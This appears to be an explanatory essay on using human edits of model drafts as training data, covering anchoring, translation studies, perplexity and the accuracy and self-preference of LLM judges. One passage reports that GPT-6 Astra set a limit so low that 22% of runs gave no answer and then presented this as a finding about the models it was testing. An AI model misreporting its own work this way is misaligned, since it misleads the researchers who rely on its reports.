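The problem remains when another model replaces the people. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) gave language models items to classify, along with an earlier label. Seeing a wrong label prevented 48% of the corrections the models would otherwise have made and turned about 10% of their correct judgements into wrong ones.

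### One person's preference

An edit that suits one person's taste can teach a model to write worse drafts for others. Suppose 60 of a hospital's 100 doctors want discharge summaries as lists and 40 want paragraphs, and each reformats every draft that comes in the other form. A model that imitates all their edits, with no information about who will read each draft, would write lists 60% of the time, and doctors would have to reformat 48% of its drafts. If it always wrote lists, they would have to reformat only 40%. If it were given each doctor's preference and followed it, no drafts would need reformatting.

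These personal edits are mostly noise for a general model, but removing them can limit how much it improves. When Jeong and colleagues reversed them along with the ungrounded edits, Qwen and Llama stayed closest to the notes, but their agreement with clinicians' summaries improved less. The filter could hardly tell personal edits from global ones, so it probably reversed many useful corrections.

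Some evidence suggests that personal models help. Today's Hospitalist reports that when the Dartmouth researchers adapted AI-drafted messages to the way individual physicians write, accuracy improved by 33% and editing time fell by 26%. The tool compares drafts with real replies, so "accuracy" may partly mean sounding like a physician. Cursor is exploring a middle course of adapting its coding agent to a particular organisation.

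Some personal habits affect the medical content. One doctor may write "possibly" where another would write "likely", and a model trained on the first doctor's edits would learn to express doubt regardless of the evidence. It would also learn that doctor's mistakes, with no edits from colleagues to offset them. A company could limit this by training the model on each doctor's layout and wording, but using changes to medical content only when the notes support them.

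## Ways to collect training examples compared

A company that wants better translations of medicine leaflets from its model can ask a translator to write a translation from scratch, edit the model's draft, choose between two drafts, describe what is wrong with a draft, or check it against the German original.

| Request | Skill needed | Cost | Likely bias | Once the drafts beat the person's own work |
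|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration from scratch | Doing the whole task well | Usually the highest | Personal habits, and facts the model never had | Teaches the model to do worse |
| Edited draft | Finding and fixing faults | Lower if the draft is good | Anchoring and over-editing | Helps while repairs outweigh damage |
| Choice between outputs | Recognising the better one | Usually low | Favouring fluent or familiar text | Helps if the person can still tell which is better |
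| Written critique | Finding and explaining faults | Varies widely | Trivial or mistaken complaints | Helps if the person can still find real faults |
| Check against a source or test | Looking things up or writing tests | Low once the test exists | Ignoring whatever the source or test leaves out | Changes least |

Someone with modest German may translate worse than the model but can still see that a draft omits the *nicht* ("not") in the source. Choosing the better of two drafts can't restore the "not" if both omit it, but editing one of them can.

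The right request also depends on the task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) graded six models on work that staff at the research group Epoch AI do regularly. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average and did worst on open-ended tasks. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then reported this as a finding about the models it was testing. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) later tested those two newer models and four others, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. But Epoch dropped basic chart-making from the evaluation because Fable 5.1 usually made an acceptable chart at the first attempt. A human demonstration of how to make a basic chart would teach such a model little, but a demonstration of how to design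 an experiment well might teach it more.

### Eleven ways to produce a translation

Liu, Riley and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Human-Only*, compared 11 ways of collecting translations, using 460 English–German passages and 1,175 Chinese–English sentences. They started with professional translations or machine drafts, and had professionals or a language model (Gemini 1.0 Ultra) edit most of them. Expert raters then marked the errors. Lower scores are better:

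| First version | Editor | English–German | Chinese–English | Relative human cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New professional translation | None | 3.79 | 2.05 | 1 |
| New professional translation | One professional | 3.53 | 1.91 | 1.6 |
| New professional translation | Two professionals in turn | 3.70 | 1.82 | 2.2 |
| New professional translation | Language model | 2.76 | 1.82 | 1 |
| Existing professional translation | None | 2.80 | 5.63 | 1 |
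| Top-ranked machine draft | None | 3.30 | 2.22 | 0 |
| Top-ranked machine draft | One professional | 2.98 | 1.87 | 0.6 |
| Top-ranked machine draft | Language model | 3.36 | 1.94 | 0 |
| Mid-ranked machine draft | None | 6.45 | 3.98 | 0 |
| Mid-ranked machine draft | One professional | 3.83 | 2.23 | 0.6 |
| Mid-ranked machine draft | Language model | 4.02 | 2.45 | 0 |

Only human editing of the top machine drafts and AI editing of new human translations were in the statistically best group for both language pairs. Human editing of machine drafts looks cheaper, but the costs are based on an assumption that editing costs 60% as much as translating. Liu and colleagues did not publish what they paid, and other studies have found that editing saves anywhere from none of the time to about half.

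For English–German, the new professional translations scored worse than the best machine drafts, but professional editors improved those drafts. So people may be worth employing as editors even when their own translations would make poor demonstrations. However, the editors and translators were different people, and the editors may have been more skilled.

The choice of translator mattered more than whether a person edited a good machine draft. The two sets of professional translations differed by 1.0 point in English–German and 3.6 points in Chinese–English, while human editing improved the top machine drafts by about 0.3 points in each language pair.

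Many of the human edits would have made weak training examples. In Chinese–English, professionals changed 71% of the top system's sentences and improved the average score by 0.35. The language model changed 11% and improved it by 0.28. If the raters scored unchanged sentences consistently, the sentences the model changed improved by about 2.5 points on average, compared with about 0.5 for those the professionals changed. The model was less selective in English–German, where it changed 61% of the passages and made the average score slightly worse.

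These systems are now old. In the 2026 WMT results, human translation from scratch ranked above human post-editing. Those rankings don't account for costs, but they are a reason not to assume that edited drafts are still the best examples.

### Training on human-written, edited and model-written answers

The best-written examples don't always train the best model. Ren, Wu and Liu (2024), in *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, trained small models on different answers to the same questions. One set was human-written and another came from GPT-4. For a third, the small model answered first and GPT-4 corrected its mistakes with as few changes as possible. The table shows how many test questions Mistral 7B then got right:

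| Task | Human-written answers | GPT-4's answers | Mistral's own answers, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 43% | 60% | 56% |
| MATH (algebra) | 21% | 30% | 31% |
| ECQA (common sense) | 68% | 72% | 70% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 28% | 35% | 35% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 32% | 37% | 41% |

Mistral did better on every task when trained on drafts corrected by GPT-4 than when trained on human-written answers, and about as well as when trained on GPT-4's own answers. The gaps were mostly smaller for Llama 2, with almost none on MBPP. Training on the corrected drafts worked well even though GPT-4 often failed to fix their mistakes.

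This result is promising for edited drafts, but GPT-4 made the corrections. Human editors might change more of the wording or add facts the model never had. A fair test would train the same model on human-written answers, human-edited drafts and unedited drafts for the same prompts. None of the training experiments described here did that.

Some later work also found little benefit from human-written solutions. *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025) had language models add steps such as checking and reconsidering to human-written solutions. Training on the edited solutions worked slightly better than training on the originals, but the resulting model only matched a baseline that hadn't learned to reason at length.

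Human writing can still teach a model things its own drafts lack. For *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), researchers trained models on high-quality books, then compared the models' writing with excerpts by people trained in creative writing. Both expert and lay readers preferred the AI's versions. Training on the books shifted the experts' preferences towards AI more than the lay readers', possibly because it removed the clichés and ornate wording that had helped the experts recognise AI prose.

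### Why unfamiliar text may teach less

Ren and colleagues attribute much of the difference to how familiar an answer is to the model. They measure this with *perplexity*, which is 1 divided by the typical probability the model gives each token. A perplexity of 2 means a typical probability of 50%.

To separate familiarity from content, researchers had GPT-4 paraphrase its own solutions and sorted the versions by perplexity. Mistral solved 30% of the test problems after training on algebra solutions with an average perplexity of 2.1, and 23% after training on paraphrases with an average of 4.7. Extra detail didn't explain the advantage of GPT-4's answers, because Mistral did worse after training on longer, step-by-step rewrites of the human solutions than after training on GPT-4's shorter ones.

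The training formula may explain this. Supervised fine-tuning pushes up the score of each correct token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gave it. In the earlier dosage example, the model gave the missing "not" a 10% chance and the other nine words 90% each. The push is 0.9 for "not" and 0.1 for each of the others, so half of the total goes to the correction.

If a translator writes "One tablet in the morning and one in the evening, with food" from scratch, and the model gives each of the 12 words a 30% chance, each word gets a push of 0.7. The part that corrects the mistake, "with food", gets only a sixth of the total push, and the rest teaches the model to phrase doses differently.

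Changing so much at once may also disrupt what the model already knows. Mistral solved 41% of the GSM8K mathematics problems before any training, 26% after training on human-written explanations of common-sense questions, and 46% after training on GPT-4's explanations. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) found a similar effect in a model that handles images and text. Training the model on its own answers disturbed its earlier knowledge less than training it on GPT-4o's answers, which had higher perplexity.

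Developers choosing among correct answers can pick the ones to which the model being trained already assigns the highest probability. Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025), in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, collected answers to about 80,000 questions from several models and kept those most probable under the model they were training. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 41.5% on coding and mathematics tests after training on these answers. It averaged 38.8% when trained only on the strongest model's answers, and 31.7% when trained on three times as many randomly chosen ones.

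Developers can also have the model rewrite an expert's answer. In *Mind the Gap* (2025), the model first tries each problem itself, and developers keep a correct attempt if there is one. Otherwise, the model retells the expert's solution in its own words. Developers use the expert's original only if every retelling is wrong.

Training examples need sound content even when their style is familiar to the model. When Ren and colleagues trained Mistral only on its own answers that had passed an automatic check, it scored 59% on the common-sense questions, compared with 68% when trained on human-written answers. Many of the answers Mistral had generated for training reached the right conclusion through bad reasoning.

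Another weakness of demonstrations from scratch is that, for long tasks, they rarely show how to recover from the model's mistakes, because an expert wouldn't have made the same ones. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025), a weaker coding agent begins a task and a stronger one takes over partway through. A human programmer could take over instead, editing work in progress rather than a finished draft.

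### A procedure for collecting edits

The following procedure is an inference from the evidence on editing and training, and none of the studies tested it as a whole.

1. Save the draft and everything the model was given. Without both, nobody can check later whether the edit helped.
2. Let editors choose "no change", and record that choice separately from drafts they never opened. Editors who have to change something will often make needless changes.
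3. Record the reason and source for each edit, such as "omission, German leaflet". This helps developers filter out ungrounded edits and separate corrections from personal taste.
4. Have people do a random share of the items without seeing the draft. Their work shows how much other editors are anchoring, and whether people still do the task better than the model.
5. Show both versions, in random order, to a judge who didn't make the edit and doesn't know which version is the draft.
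6. Keep the edit only if the edited version wins. Ties, such as changing "twice daily" to "twice a day", don't count as wins.

The last step greatly reduces the share of damaging edits. When 10% of drafts are wrong, the editor from the earlier examples makes 50 repairs and 45 damaging edits per 1,000 drafts, so 47% of the edits are damaging. A judge who is right 80% of the time keeps 40 of the repairs and 9 of the damaging edits, which lowers that share to 18% (9 of 49).

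| Judge's accuracy | Repairs kept (of 50) | Damaging edits kept (of 45) | Share of kept edits that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 | 22.5 | 47% |
| 60% | 30 | 18 | 38% |
| 80% | 40 | 9 | 18% |
| 90% | 45 | 4.5 | 9% |

This loses ten repairs. If two judges made independent mistakes and both had to approve each edit, they would keep 32 repairs and about two damaging edits, so 5% of the kept edits would be wrong. Real judges tend to overlook the same things, so the benefit would be smaller.

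Developers could also use the 46 rejected edits by reversing each preference pair to mark the draft as the winner. The draft was better in 36 of the 46 cases, so about 22% of the reversed pairs would be wrong.

The judge must be more accurate when the model makes fewer mistakes. If only 1% of the drafts are wrong, the editor makes five repairs and 49.5 damaging edits. If a judge with 80% accuracy filters these edits, 71% of those it keeps are still damaging. The judge would have to be right more than 91% of the time for most of the kept edits to be repairs.

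Judging also adds to the cost. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, professionals changed 68% of the best English–German machine drafts, so a judge would have had to make about two comparisons for every three passages.

### Who can judge the edits

People who know the subject are the natural choice to judge edits, particularly when quality depends on what readers need, but they often disagree. Baig, Joren and Benton built the TASTE benchmark from 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, in which the right answer is the proposal that experienced researchers prefer. They estimate that an experienced researcher would get 77% right. At that accuracy, about 21% of the edits kept in the example above would be wrong.

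The AI models tested did worse, scoring from 41%, no better than chance, to 60% for Claude Fable 5. AI judges can do better on more ordinary material. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) cites research from 2023 in which GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time about which answers in a conversation were better. Using a model to judge thousands of edits also costs much less than paying people to do it.

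The main worry is *self-preference*, a model's tendency to rate its own output higher than other judges would. A judge with this bias could discard the edits its developers were paying for.

A model may choose its own answer because that answer is better, not because the model is biased. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) accounts for this by comparing how different models rank the same medical answer. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. This bias was slightly stronger when the judges weren't told who wrote the answers, and removing the scoring instructions didn't weaken it.

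More capable models may not be fairer judges. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied 20 models. According to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), the study found that greater capability doesn't reduce self-preference and can make it worse.

Familiarity may partly explain why models prefer their own answers. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites research that links self-preference to perplexity, which also predicted which answers Mistral learned from best. If so, a model may favour the text that is easiest for it to learn from, whether or not it is correct.

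An edited draft keeps most of the model's wording, so self-preference may be weaker for edits than for whole answers. It can still remove useful corrections from the training data while lowering the share of bad edits. Suppose a judge that favours drafts accepts 65% of the repairs and only 5% of the damaging edits. It keeps about 32 repairs and two damaging edits, so 6% of the kept edits are wrong, compared with 18% for the unbiased judge. But it discards 17 or 18 repairs, while the unbiased judge discards ten. If it discarded those repairs because it failed to detect the errors they fixed, they were probably the corrections the model most needed.

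Using a different company's model as the judge should help, because judges can also favour models from their own family. However, Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, found that judges favoured stories from their own model family only slightly.

Developers can also train a judge on people's edits. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) used one to choose between edited versions of AI prose. Experts ranked its choices best on average for fiction, nonfiction and marketing, with drafts from both GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. They agreed with the judge more strongly on fiction, which made up most of its training data, so developers need to check a judge trained on one kind of text before using it on another.

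Tests avoid the bias that judges can have toward their own writing, and for code they are easy to run on both the original and the edited version. But a test can pass a right answer reached by bad reasoning, as the check on Mistral's common-sense answers did, and it can't measure whether a letter to a patient is kind.

Judges also need to inspect the work itself. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a bathroom design for which GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was malformed. The organisation built an AI judge that opens the files in real applications, as a client would, but still considers human judges necessary.

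A company could combine the three kinds of judge. Tests would first reject edits that break something, and another company's model would compare most of the remaining edits with the original drafts. People would judge a random sample and any edit where a mistake could injure someone. In the sample, the company should count the good edits that the AI judge rejected as well as the bad ones it accepted, because a judge that always preferred the draft would never accept a bad edit.
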